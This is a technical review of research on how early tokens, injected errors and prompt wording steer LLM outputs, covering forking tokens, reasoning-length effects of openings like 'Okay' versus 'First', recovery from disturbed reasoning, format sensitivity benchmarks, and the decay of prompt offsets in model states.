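The branching factor usually falls as a text grows, in both base and chat models. Yang, Li and Holtzman tested whether the model's own text causes this by replacing the start of a run with random tokens. The branching factor jumped, then fell again as the model kept writing. It also rose when the model received unexpected news in the middle of a task, such as an event that ruined part of a plan, though it rose less in heavily aligned models.

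Liu, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *The Direction of Ignorance*, found a similar pattern with a different method. They measured how much a model's predictions rely on overall word frequency, which is a sensible guess when the model has little else to go on. This reliance fell as a coherent passage went on, and jumped when they spliced in a second article on another subject. It stayed high throughout when they shuffled the words of a passage. A longer context therefore reduces the reliance only if the text carries usable information.

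A falling branching factor means that the next token has become easier to predict from the prefix. It would fall whether every run was heading for the same ending or each had locked into its own, so the fall alone is not evidence of path dependence. Only comparing outcomes across runs can distinguish the two cases.

Yang, Li and Holtzman tested commitment directly. They cut a reasoning model's texts at the 25th or the 200th token and had the model write a new continuation. Accuracy dropped at both points, and they concluded that the model had locked into its path, so that late departures cause errors. The drop does not support this conclusion. The product formula for the probability of a text implies that keeping the first part of a sampled text and redrawing the rest with the same settings gives a text with the same distribution as the original. Average accuracy should therefore not change,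 however committed the model is. The new texts must have differed from the originals in some other way, such as the sampling settings or how the originals were selected.

### Uncertain tokens are often not forks

Forking Paths Analysis takes a lot of compute, so much of the later work uses entropy to find forks, which requires only a single run. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* calls high-entropy tokens "forking tokens". Many of these tokens were words that connect steps of an argument, such as "wait", "however" and "because".

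A model's next-token probabilities can be spread over several options (high entropy) even when the choice has no consequences. *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025) cites the choice between "company" and "company's", which counts as a fork when measured by entropy, although the text means the same either way. Instead of relying on entropy, that paper replaced tokens and sampled continuations to see what changed. *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compared high-entropy tokens with planning tokens, which set out the plan of a solution. Most planning tokens had high entropy, but fewer than 10 per cent of high-entropy tokens were planning tokens. The rest mostly varied the phrasing or a detail of the calculation.

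Different shortcuts can select different tokens. *Fork-Think with Confidence* (2026) used the model's confidence to choose where to branch. On the AIME 2024 competition problems, 83 per cent of its branching points fell within or right after a key reasoning step, often in the middle of an equation. The most common tokens there were variables, digits and operators. In *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, by contrast, low-entropy tokens typically included parts of mathematical expressions.

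In *From Candidate Tokens to Final Outcomes*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) made the most thorough measurement of how these choices affect the answer. They took 500 maths problems that Qwen3-1.7B, a small reasoning model, solved in two to six of eight attempts. In one text per problem, they picked a position, nearly always among the 5 per cent with the highest entropy. They then sampled 128 continuations from each token that had a probability of at least 1 per cent at that position, almost 350,000 continuations in all.

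On average, the best candidate led to the right answer 7.3 percentage points more often than the worst. In a tenth of cases the gap exceeded 14.1 points. Even these modest figures overstate the effect, because comparing the highest and lowest of several noisy estimates exaggerates the difference. There were between five and six candidates per position. If five candidates all had a true success rate of 50 per cent, 128 continuations from each would produce an average gap of about 10 points by chance. At 90 per cent, the gap would be about 6 points.

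Some of the differences are nevertheless real. Yang, Wang and colleagues trained a simple predictor to rate candidate tokens from the model's internal activity, then used it to choose the token at up to 64 high-entropy positions per text. Accuracy on new texts rose from 50.2 to 54.5 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval for the gain of 0.6 to 8.3 points. Choosing a plausible token at random at those positions gave 51.8 per cent, which is statistically indistinguishable from ordinary sampling, though individual answers may still change. The model's own probabilities helped little in telling good candidates from bad ones.

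In rare cases, a single token can still do great damage. *Cliff Tokens* (2026) searched maths solutions for single tokens at which the chance of reaching the right answer collapses. Deleting the first such token and continuing from there generally worked better than keeping it. Some of these tokens were not visible mistakes, and a solution could recover if the model later corrected itself. These results fit the small average effects in Qwen3-1.7B, because a randomly chosen uncertain token usually matters little and this search looked for the worst ones.

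Entropy may still partly indicate how settled a model is. In *Are language models aware of the road not taken?*, Zur, Geiger and colleagues (2025) found that altering reasoning models' internal activity steered them more easily at tokens where they were more uncertain.

### Plot and style

Nearly all this work concerns answers that are right or wrong. Forking Paths Analysis included one creative task, StoryCloze, but recorded only which of two prescribed endings each story reached. It found change points in just 7 per cent of those texts. None of the token-by-token studies measured tone or style.

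One word can redirect the plot of an open-ended story. In *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs*, Rios-Sialer (2026) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, for a very short love story about a nurse and supplied the first words, "At the altar, the nurse and". Three other models judged about 200 stories for each version. With this opening alone, the nurse was male in about 2 per cent of stories and the couple was same-sex in 3 per cent. Adding "his partner" raised these figures to 87 and 20 per cent. Adding "her partner" changed little because the nurse was already nearly always a woman.

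In about 12 per cent of the stories where "his" was forced, the nurse was still a woman, usually because the text introduced a new male character who falls in love with her. In these stories the model's default overrode the early word within a paragraph. "His" also does not really qualify as a forking token, because a forking token needs a probable alternative. Only 2 per cent of the unforced stories had male nurses, so Haiku must seldom have written "his" unprompted, and a change of seed will rarely have the same effect as typing the word.

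The best evidence on style comes from *Narrative Flattening* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave OLMo, an open model with 32 billion parameters, the first 40 to 90 per cent of published stories and sampled five continuations of each opening at four stages of the model's training. At each stage, continuations of the same opening differed only because of the random seed, and their style varied much less after alignment training. The variance fell to 0.83 of the base model's after the first alignment stage, in which the model learns from example answers, and to around 0.4 after the later ones.

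The opening also lost influence. The stories came from *The New Yorker*, a writing workshop and a website where anyone can publish. On a scale where zero means identical distributions of style, the human endings from different sources differed by up to 0.61, and the fully trained model's endings by at most 0.01. The model was given at least 40 per cent of each human story, yet it wrote in nearly the same style whichever source it was continuing. Li and colleagues call this style an attractor, which fits the sense used here. The base model received only the story, while the later versions received an instruction in chat format, so the change of format may explain some of the first drop in variation. It cannot explain the further drop between the later stages, which all used the same format.

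## How the opening of a reasoning text affects its length and correctness

Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, and the first word of that working can change its length. *Beyond the Opening* measured this in three models, Qwen-1.5B, Qwen-7B and Llama-8B, that had learned to reason by imitating texts from the much larger DeepSeek-R1. On GSM8K, over 92 per cent of their reasoning texts began with "Okay", "Alright", "To" or "First". Those that began with "Okay" or "Alright" were much longer on average than those with "To" or "First".

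The difference in length remained when the researchers forced each of the four openings on every problem, so it wasn't simply a result of the models opening with "Okay" on harder problems. On one problem about a sister's age, Qwen-7B wrote 125 tokens after "First" and went straight to the answer. After "Okay" it wrote 1,030 tokens and checked its result repeatedly. When the opening isn't forced, the model samples the first token like any other, so a new seed can have the same effect.

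None of these words carries any information about the problem. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) links their effect to training. It tested models trained on a mixture of DeepSeek-V3 solutions, which run straight through, and DeepSeek-R1 solutions, which often backtrack. Whether the reasoning opened with "Let" or "To" could drastically change its structure, length and accuracy on the same question. If one word mostly preceded direct solutions in training and another mostly preceded backtracking, the opening word would determine which kind of solution the model produced. The strategy a model used also correlated with irrelevant features of the wording rather than with the structure of the problem.

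### Two routes of influence

An early token can affect later text indirectly, by shaping the words that come next, which then shape the rest. It can also do so directly, because it stays in the prefix, where the model can attend to it at any later step.

*Beyond the Opening* tested whether the first token of a reasoning text affects its length directly or only through the words generated just after it. The study took texts that began with "Okay" or "Alright", replaced only that token, kept the next 199 tokens, and let the model continue. In Qwen-7B, the remainder averaged 1,019 tokens with the original opening, 483 with "To" and 347 with "First", so the first token affected length even when the next 199 tokens were the same. Accuracy barely changed, at 94.8, 93.7 and 94.5 per cent respectively.

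In one of these problems, a shop owner sells goldfish to pay for a new tank. When "Okay" came first, Qwen-7B wrote 659 tokens after the shared text and rechecked its answer of 110 several times. With "First" instead, it reached 110 in 224 tokens.

The direct effect of changing a word fades slowly. When the researchers switched a word to "First" and kept only the 49 tokens after it, the rest of Qwen-7B's text shrank to 27 per cent of its original length. When they kept 199 tokens, it shrank to 34 per cent.

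The 49-token version also makes it possible to compare the two routes, because nearly all the texts were long enough to make the swap in both directions. The table shows how many tokens the models went on to write on GSM8K, averaged over the two words in each pair.

| First token | Next 49 tokens come from a text that began with | Qwen-1.5B | Qwen-7B | Llama-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Okay" or "Alright" | "Okay" or "Alright" | 1,609 | 1,139 | 1,504 |
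| "To" or "First" | "Okay" or "Alright" | 309 | 360 | 574 |
| "Okay" or "Alright" | "To" or "First" | 740 | 181 | 289 |
| "To" or "First" | "To" or "First" | 118 | 120 | 108 |

The first token and the 49 tokens after it both affect the length of the remaining text, and their relative strength depends on the model. In Qwen-7B, changing only the first token cut the remaining text from 1,139 tokens to 360, while changing only the next 49 cut it to 181. Llama-8B shows the same pattern. In Qwen-1.5B, the first token had a larger effect than the 49 that followed. On the harder problems of MATH-500, the two effects were about equally strong in Qwen-7B.

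The opening affects the remaining length partly because some texts get further into the solution in the same number of tokens. After 50 tokens, a text that began with "First" may already be calculating, while one that began with "Okay" may still be restating the question, so the model has more left to write.

The first token's direct influence is concentrated at a small share of later positions. At each position, the researchers compared the next-token probabilities under two different first tokens, with the same text in between. The most sensitive 10 per cent of positions accounted for 69 to 82 per cent of the total difference. The researchers then blocked attention to the first token wherever the difference exceeded a threshold. On the two maths sets, this shrank the gap in length between texts starting with "First" and those starting with "Okay" by 51 to 96 per cent. Blocking attention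 at every third position shrank the gap less, even though it affected more positions.

A second intervention left "First" in place but, at the sensitive positions, drew the next token from the probabilities the model would have computed if the text had opened with "Okay". This made the texts 3.7 to 7.9 times as long, even though it was applied at fewer than a tenth of the positions. A small number of choices, such as whether to check a result again, can therefore change the length by hundreds of tokens.

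Blocking attention to the first token does not remove all of its direct influence, because changing that token also changes the model's internal activity at every token after it, and later positions can draw on that activity. This may be why some of the gap remained. The result was weaker on HumanEval, a set of programming tasks, where changing a long opening to a short one reduced the remainder by only 5 to 13 per cent. For two of the three models, blocking at every third position worked better there than blocking at the sensitive ones. All three models had been trained to imitate the same source, so models with different training may respond differently.

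### When longer reasoning helps

The first token can change correctness as well as length, mainly on harder problems. On MATH-500, replacing "To" or "First" with "Okay" and keeping the next 49 tokens raised Qwen-7B's accuracy from 75.8 to 86.4 per cent and Llama-8B's from 58.6 to 78.1 per cent. The rest of Qwen-7B's response grew from an average of 333 tokens to 1,786.

Shortening the reasoning reduced accuracy much less. When "First" replaced "Okay" or "Alright", Qwen-7B's remainder on MATH-500 shrank by 44 per cent, but its accuracy fell only from 88.3 to 87.1 per cent. One reason may be that the prefix still contained 49 tokens from the longer kind of text and the remainder still averaged 1,652 tokens, about five times as many as in texts that originally began with "To" or "First". Much of what the model dropped was probably unnecessary checking.

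### Openings from right and wrong answers

A longer opening can contain an idea, good or bad, about how to solve the problem. Sun and colleagues tested such openings with models that had also learned from DeepSeek-R1, using problems from AIME 2024 and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. For each problem they collected four correct and four incorrect texts, kept the first 15 per cent of each, and had the same model write eight new continuations.

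Compared with ordinary runs, accuracy fell by up to 27.5 percentage points after openings from incorrect texts and rose by up to 20.2 points after openings from correct ones. The 14-billion-parameter model had the largest fall, on AIME 2024. In a similar earlier test with ten bad openings per model, *Learning from Peers in Reasoning Models* (2025) found drops of nearly 20 points, including in QwQ-32B, a larger reasoning model.

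The size of the gap has a useful meaning. Let V be the chance that a run succeeds once its opening is fixed, and p the average of V, which is the chance of success from the prompt alone. Openings with a high V are over-represented among correct texts, and openings with a low V among incorrect ones. For a single problem, the expected accuracy of new continuations is therefore

after openings from correct texts: p + Var(V)/p,

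after openings from incorrect texts: p − Var(V)/(1 − p),

where Var(V) is the variance of V. The difference between the two is Var(V)/(p(1 − p)). Since p(1 − p) is the variance of the outcome itself, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, the gap equals the share of that variance which the opening has already settled. It is zero if openings don't matter and 100 points if they decide everything.

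Suppose half the openings lead to a correct answer 70 per cent of the time and the other half 30 per cent. New continuations will then be correct 58 per cent of the time if their openings come from correct texts, and 42 per cent if they come from incorrect ones. This 16-point gap is smaller than the 40-point difference between the two kinds of opening because either kind can lead to a right or wrong answer.

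The gap between Sun and colleagues' largest fall and largest rise would be 47.7 points if both had come from the same model and test. Even then, the first 15 per cent of the text would account for less than half of the variation between runs, provided the ordinary runs were on the same problems. That is a large share for so little text, but the researchers' term "lock-in" overstates it. When they lengthened the opening, the effect levelled off once the opening made up about 35 per cent of the text.

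The opening has less effect on the outcome in other models. *The First Few Tokens Are All You Need* (2025) sampled 32 continuations from each token of solutions by two chat models, and found that errors mostly arose in later steps. The early steps were very similar from run to run, so differences between openings could have little effect. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the chance of success rose from 54.2 per cent at the start to 96.2 per cent by token 512. Reasoning models write far more, so the first 15 per cent of a reasoning text can be longer than a chat model's whole solution and may include a complete first attempt.

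### True and false completions of the same prompt

A short factual statement can go wrong at its first word. In *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment*, Akarlar (2026) had Qwen2.5-1.5B complete 61 prompts 20 times each at temperature 0.7. This is a small model that does not write long reasoning. Some prompts asked for facts, some mentioned things that don't exist, and others contained a false premise, such as that the Amazon flows through Europe. A program labelled the completions by searching for right and wrong phrases.

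For 27 prompts, the model wrote at least two correct completions and at least two false ones. "The capital of Myanmar is a city called" gave 3 correct completions and 17 false ones. One correct completion continued with "Naypyidaw", and one false completion continued with "Yangon", the country's largest city.

Akarlar calls this an early commitment because the next-token probabilities of correct and false runs were identical before the first token and usually very different right after it. But one would expect the same pattern without any commitment. All runs have the same prefix before the first token, and once one run contains "Naypyidaw" and another "Yangon", the model is predicting the next word of different sentences. Measuring commitment would require the resampling test for forking tokens.

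The study's main experiment used activation patching, which copies part of a model's internal state from one run into another and then lets the second run continue. The state is a long list of numbers that the model updates in each of its 28 layers. Akarlar copied it at one layer and one token at a time, between correct and false runs of the same prompt. Copying from a false run into a correct one produced a false completion in up to 87.5 per cent of trials, while copying in the other direction produced a correct completion in at most 33.3 per cent. Akarlar concludes that false completions form an attractor that is easy to enter and hard to leave.

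The evidence for this asymmetry is weak, because the controls cover only repair. Patching a state from a correct run of a different prompt into a false run gave a correct completion in 12.5 per cent of trials, and starting again without patching gave one in 10.4 per cent. In Akarlar's full results, the 27 prompts produced false completions 55 per cent of the time without any patching, and correct ones 32 per cent. Patching correct runs made them false in 54 to 88 per cent of trials, depending on the layer.

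The patching tests used only eight prompts, on which fresh completions were correct 10.4 per cent of the time. The rest must have been false or impossible to classify. A fair comparison would continue the correct runs from the same token without a patch, or with a state patched in from another correct run. Without this comparison, the tests cannot show whether states from false runs carry something specific to false answers or whether any disturbance would return the model to its fresh-start accuracy.

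The highest rates are also unreliable. Each combination of layer and direction had 24 trials, and Akarlar reported the best of 28 layers. On average across layers, patching damaged 68.5 per cent of correct runs and repaired 16 per cent of false ones. Even if those were the true rates at every layer, chance alone would bring the best layer to at least 87.5 per cent for damage, or 33.3 per cent for repair, more than half the time. The 87.5 per cent came from copying the state at layer 20 just after the first token. In two further sweeps that included the same test, the rate was between 58 and 67 per cent. Akarlar acknowledges the small samples and calls the best-layer results exploratory.

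Repair may also be harder because the patch changes the model's internal state but not the words already written, so a run that has written "Yangon" still has "Yangon" in its prefix. There are also many more ways to complete a sentence falsely than correctly, so an arbitrary disturbance is more likely to turn a true completion false than the reverse.

Akarlar's evidence about the prompt is stronger. The model's internal state at the end of the prompt predicted how often that prompt would lead to false completions, with a correlation of 0.776 on prompts left out of the fit. Most of this correlation came from differences between types of prompt, and within the three largest types it was not statistically significant. The state may therefore mainly reflect the type of prompt, such as one that mentions an invented treaty, which nearly always leads to a false completion. The prompt sets the probability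 of a false completion, and sampling determines the result when that probability is not close to 0 or 1.

### Recovering from a bad start

A reasoning model has a chance to correct an early error because it can write "Wait" and go back. Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) tested this in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* They took correct reasoning texts from nine open models and inserted material such as a wrong step, an invented mathematical fact or a paragraph from Wikipedia at points between 10 and 90 per cent of the way through. They then sampled eight continuations and counted a model as having recovered if at least five reached the right answer.

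On 600 competition maths problems, most models recovered from disturbances to their reasoning almost every time. For example, when a passage about slavery and the American Constitution interrupted a problem about a two-digit number, one model wrote "Wait, hold on" and returned to the problem. Early disturbances did more harm than late ones, and the smallest model recovered least often.

Models needed extra text to recover from a disturbance. In the median model, an inserted Wikipedia passage made the reasoning 2.6 times as long, while a wrong step made it 16 per cent longer. Models expressed doubt more often right after the disturbance and returned to their usual level within about five sentences.

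Rewording the earlier reasoning without changing its content lowered accuracy more consistently than any other change. The rewording removed expressions of doubt, and the models then continued in the same confident style. Expressions of doubt fell from 15 per cent of sentences in undisturbed texts to about 8 per cent in the continuations, and most models wrote much shorter texts.

Recovery from a disturbance depends more on the model that continues a text than on the one that began it. Von Recum and colleagues had models take over each other's disturbed texts 30 per cent of the way through. QwQ-32B recovered on 97 to 99 per cent of problems, whichever model had written the opening. A 1.5-billion-parameter model recovered on only 65 to 68 per cent, even when it took over from QwQ-32B.

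The two kinds of experiment used different problems and different errors, which may explain why these results seem to conflict with the large drops after bad openings. Von Recum and colleagues kept only problems that every model had solved, and inserted outside mistakes into sound reasoning. Sun and colleagues used openings that the model had written itself and that had led it to a wrong answer. A mistake plausible enough for the model to write is probably harder for it to reject later. Adding "wait" or "however" after the model's own bad openings restored at most 9.2 points of accuracy.

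Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning*, found that even a small numerical error could be hard for models to reject if it came with a convincing solution. They took a model's own correct write-up of a problem, removed the stated answer, and placed the write-up at the start of a new reasoning text, followed by "Alternatively". In a second version, they also replaced any remaining instances of the correct number with one that was off by 1 or 10. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B was right 94.8 per cent of the time with the correct write-up and 28.5 per cent with the altered one. For Qwen3-8B, the figures were 71.4 and 37.0 per cent. The comparison exaggerates the harm, because the correct version gives the model an almost complete solution that it would not normally have.

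In a second test, Liao and colleagues compared models' accuracy when they started fresh with their accuracy when they continued from a wrong opening. The test used 53 competition problems, each with a flawed first step from which two smaller models had failed to recover. Most of the eight open models lost between 3.7 and 11.4 points of accuracy when they had to continue from the flawed step. The largest, Qwen3-235B-A22B, lost no accuracy, although it solved only 47.2 per cent of the problems either way. One problem accounts for almost two points, so the smaller losses could be due to chance. There are no comparable results for closed models because the test requires placing text inside a model's reasoning, which commercial services generally do not allow.

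Backtracking helps more on some tasks than on others. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) examined texts with at least one detected failure and counted how many still ended in the right answer. On tasks that reward step-by-step work, reasoning models recovered two to three times as often as ordinary chat models, though they recovered only 23 per cent of the time on one set of visual puzzles. On LogiQA2, a set of logic questions, the chat models recovered more often. The recovery rate was 39 percentage points higher for texts that contained self-correction than for those without it, but this is a correlation, and errors that are easier to spot may also be easier to fix.

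A model can also recover from an error without correcting it in the text. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) inserted errors into reasoning texts and found that models often gave the right final answer even though the written reasoning remained wrong.

When a model does not recover by itself, removing the bad part of the text can help. In a geometry problem in *Thinking Traps in Long Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a model wrongly assumed that the corners of a polygon lay on a circle and later argued for that assumption. When the researchers cut the text just before the assumption and restarted the model from there, it found the correct shape and solved the problem. Information from other runs can also help. In *Learning from Peers in Reasoning Models*, parallel runs on the same problem exchanged short summaries of their work, which reduced the loss from bad openings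 in a 14-billion-parameter model from 19.9 to 7.8 points.

In *Inject a Turn, Not a Token*, Jeon, Cho and colleagues (2026) cut Qwen3-4B's failed attempts at AIME 2026 problems at ten evenly spaced points and sampled 16 continuations from each. In their examples, the chance of success was high after early cuts, then dropped sharply and stayed low. Adding "Wait", "Hmm", an instruction to try a different way, or even "turtle" at the cut made little difference. The same words worked much better as a new message from the user.

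Jeon and colleagues built a correction method on this result. One small classifier flags runs that are probably wrong, and another chooses where to cut the text. The method then adds a new user message, "Resolve this concisely." Averaged over four models and six maths tests, accuracy rose from 37.1 to 55.3 per cent. Part of the gain may come from the request to be brief, since a text that reaches the token limit without an answer counts as wrong. But brevity cannot explain why the same instruction works better as a user message than inside the model's own text. Jeon and colleagues suggest that a model treats a short phrase in its own text as part of its current reasoning, and a new message as an instruction to change course.

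## How much prompt wording matters, and for how long

Two prompts that ask for the same thing in different words can make runs diverge from the first token. Most experiments on wording score short answers, so they show how large the effect can be but not how long it lasts in a longer text.

### Seventy-six points from formatting

In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) measured how much accuracy depends on a prompt's layout. Their method, FormatSpread, describes a layout by the labels, separators and spaces around the text of a problem. For example, a layout might put "Passage:" before the text and two vertical bars between the text and "Answer:". Two layouts count as equivalent if they share the same structure and label words. "PASSAGE" can replace "Passage", and a line break can replace the bars, but "Text" cannot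 replace "Passage". The labels of multiple-choice options can also change from (A) to [A] or to Roman numerals.

The researchers took 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks and sampled ten equivalent prompt formats for each. They kept the worked examples in the prompt and their order the same throughout. The spread for a task is the accuracy with the best format minus the accuracy with the worst. To save computation, FormatSpread uses the results so far to draw a plausible accuracy for every format, tests the format with the highest draw on a new batch of problems, and repeats. It uses half its computing budget to find the best format this way and the other half to find the worst.

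The median spread between prompt formats was 7.5 percentage points, and the largest was 76, in LLaMA-2-13B, an open model with 13 billion parameters. For GPT-3.5, with 320 formats, the median was 6.4 points and the maximum 56. Larger models, more worked examples and instruction training did not remove the effect. No format was best for every model. When LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led the other by at least 2 points in one format, there was a 14 per cent chance that the other model would lead by at least 2 points in another format.

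*A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) reports that changing only the separator between worked examples in a prompt can shift accuracy by 30 points. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites a 2024 result in which Llama-2-70B-chat scored 9 per cent with its worst prompt and 45 points more with its best.

### How much of the gap comes from scoring

Sclar and colleagues mostly counted the permitted answer with the highest probability as the model's answer. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that rigid methods like this one exaggerate the effect of wording, because a model can give the right answer in a form the method does not expect.

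Researchers tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 versions of the instructions, and scored the answers both with the usual rigid method and with an LLM judge, a second language model that compares each answer with the correct one. On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, the accuracy of the open model Gemma-2-9B ranged from 25 to 90 per cent under the rigid method, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the standard deviation fell to 0.5 points, and the average correlation between the rankings of four open models under different instructions rose from 0.30 to 0.92, where 1 means the same order every time. On MATH, where the rigid method used a rule-based program that could recognise equivalent expressions, the rankings were stable with either method.

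Hua and colleagues conclude that prompt sensitivity is largely an artefact of scoring, but their check with human annotators supports a narrower conclusion. The annotators marked the answers to 50 questions per benchmark, each asked in all 12 versions. On 27 per cent of the questions, at least one version changed whether the answer was correct. The share was 48 per cent on GPQA Diamond, the graduate-level science set, and still 14 per cent on ARC-Challenge, in the same Gemma model whose overall accuracy hardly moved. When a change of wording makes some answers wrong and others right, the effects cancel out in the average, as they did when researchers switched number formats. The wording can therefore matter to a user who asks one question even when it barely changes a benchmark score.

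*JudgeSense* (2026) notes that replacing rigid scoring with a judge leaves open how sensitive the judge is to its own prompt. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two equivalent judging prompts led GPT-4o-mini to prefer the same response on 8 of 10 questions, and GPT-4.1-mini on 7 of 10. But choosing the better of two responses leaves more room for doubt than checking an answer against a known one, and Hua and colleagues got nearly the same results on ARC-Challenge with a different judge.

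### Newer models

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) tested newer systems, including two commercial models from 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy four of the models lost between the original prompt and the worst version for each kind of change, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks. Padding means extra spaces, quotation marks or line breaks around the prompt.

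| Model | Typos, spacing and missing words | Padding | Added persona or other context | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Paraphrases lower scores only a little, except for GPT-5, which ran with minimal reasoning. GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases, which may have made some questions easier by standardising the language. Typos and similar damage lower every model's score by several points. All these figures overstate the effect of a typical change because they use the worst version in each group. When Claude Opus 4.5 reasoned before answering, its average loss under the three most damaging word-level changes fell only slightly, from 2.8 to 2.4 points.

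Romanou and colleagues also estimated how much of the variation in correctness comes from wording. Let pᵢ be the share of wordings with which a model answers question i correctly, and p the average over all questions. The total variance splits into two parts:

p(1 − p) = Var(pᵢ) + average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ).

The first part of the variance reflects differences in difficulty between questions, and the second reflects changes of wording within a question. Wording accounted for about half the variance in most of the open models and more than a quarter in the commercial ones. These figures are upper limits. Each wording had only one run, so they also include any other differences between runs.

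Wording can account for a large share of the variance in correctness and still change few answers. If pᵢ is the share of wordings that lead to a correct answer on question i, two wordings chosen at random disagree on that question with probability 2pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). The average rate of disagreement is therefore twice the variance that comes from wording. A model that is right 90 per cent of the time has a total variance of 0.09, so if a quarter of that comes from wording, two wordings disagree on 4.5 per cent of questions. If a model is right 60 per cent of the time and half the variance comes from wording, they disagree on 24 per cent.

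### Open-ended answers

*Beyond Prompt Engineering* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2026) studied how prompt wording affects longer answers, rather than the single decision in a multiple-choice test. It used 12,000 instructions for tasks such as coding and creative writing. One model rewrote each instruction in ten ways, and another scored the quality of the answers from 1 to 100. Scores varied less between wordings for instructions with higher average scores, and the relationship was strong (R² = 0.70).

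Xie and colleagues call this a scaling law, but the scoring alone would produce much of the pattern. A scale that stops at 100 leaves little room for variation around a high average, and a single bad answer both lowers the average and raises the variation. If one of eleven scores of 90 drops to 20, the average falls to 84 and the standard deviation rises from zero to 20. Some of the rewrites also changed more than the wording of the request, adding irrelevant background or vague conditions.

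In a more useful experiment, they made prompts more specific by adding technical terms and explicit instructions, which reduced the variation in scores on coding tasks by 41 per cent. "Check the inputs" could mean checking their type or checking whether their values make sense, while "Validate function parameters" is less ambiguous. A vague prompt leaves more choices open during generation, and small differences in wording can then affect those choices.

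*Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues, 2026) separated the effect of the prompt from that of random sampling. The researchers asked 12 models, including GPT 5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, to suggest uses for a plastic bottle. They used ten prompts, with 100 runs per prompt, and an automated system rated the originality of every idea.

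| Source of variation | Originality | Number of ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 36% | 4% |
| Model | 41% | 51% |
| Repeated runs of one model with one prompt | 11% | 34% |

The remaining variation came from prompts that affected some models more than others. Synonyms, reordered information and typos gave about the same originality as the original prompt, so these small changes do not explain the prompt's large share of the variation in originality. Telling the model that it was the most creative person on the planet had a much larger effect, raising the originality of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.1 to more than two standard deviations above their averages across all prompts, but that of Llama 3.3 70B to only about half a standard deviation above its average.

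Models could follow a style instruction through the whole output. In one experiment, where the average list had 48 ideas, 99.99 per cent of the ideas contained no colon when the prompt banned titles and colons. The ban also reduced the share of unique ideas by 5.9 percentage points. Many models normally put a title and a colon before each idea, and without these they repeated the same phrases more often.

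Haase and colleagues studied lists of one-line ideas, and Xie and colleagues scored quality, so neither tested whether paraphrasing a prompt changes the tone or persona of long prose. The OLMo experiment gives some reason to expect a small effect in heavily trained chat models, since the published stories it used differed from each other far more than two paraphrases do and still had little influence on the style of the endings.

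### The same poem after a different prompt

A prompt, like the first token of a reasoning text, can affect later text both directly and by changing the words in between. Researchers test how long the direct influence lasts by placing the same text after two different prompts and measuring what still differs inside the model or in its predictions.

In *Production and Perception in LLMs*, Marklová, Milička and colleagues (2026) had Llama-3.1-8B, a base model, write 100 tokens of verse about each of 1,089 animals or pairs of animals. Each prompt was "Please write a poem about" followed by the subject. The researchers recorded the probability of every token, then put the same poem after other prompts and had the model compute the probabilities again.

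Changing the opening of the request to "I would like you to write" shifted the probability of a token by 0.010 on average. Longer rewordings, such as one from a parent whose child wanted to hear a poem, shifted it by up to 0.024. A prompt that set a different task, rating the poem, shifted it by 0.034. A substantial rewording can thus have more than half the effect of changing the task.

The shifts shrank as the poem went on. According to the fitted curves, the rating prompt's effect halved between the 10th and 100th tokens, from 0.041 to 0.020. The effect of the simple rewording started much smaller and faded more slowly, from 0.010 to 0.008. Some of the decline may occur because later tokens are usually easier to predict. If a token has a probability of 0.99 under both prompts, the two sets of predictions can differ only slightly.

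Small shifts in token probabilities can make sampled runs with the same seed diverge, as rounding can. If the probabilities differ by at least 0.010 at a typical token, the runs have roughly a 60 per cent chance of diverging within the first 100 tokens.

### The prompt offset

Xiang (2026) applied the same idea to the model's internal state in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*. The title refers to a result in physics that a black hole keeps only a few properties of the matter that formed it.

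Let x and x′ be two prompts and c a text that follows both. If h(x + c, t) is the internal state in one layer at token t of the shared text, the prompt offset is

Δ(t) = h(x′ + c, t) − h(x + c, t).

The text is the same in both cases, so any difference between the states must come from the prompts. If the offset is zero, the model's state in that layer no longer depends on which prompt it received.

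Xiang tested five small base models, three Pythia models with 160 million to 1 billion parameters and two Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion. The tests used 100 pairs of each of four kinds of prompts: prompts that differed in one word, paraphrases, the same sentence in English and French, and unrelated prompts. Eight Wikipedia passages followed each pair. Xiang averaged the offset over blocks of 16 tokens and over the eight passages to keep the part that did not depend on the passage.

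The size of the offset fell approximately as a power law,

size of Δ(t) ≈ A × t^(−α),

where A depends on the two prompts and α sets the speed of the decay. Beyond the first layers, α was about 0.55 to 0.7 in trained models. At α = 0.6, an offset shrinks to a quarter of its size when the distance from the prompt grows tenfold, and to about 6 per cent when it grows a hundredfold. The fading in the earlier example of formal and casual sentences had a fixed half-life, but a power law does not. Here each halving takes about three times as many tokens as the one before.

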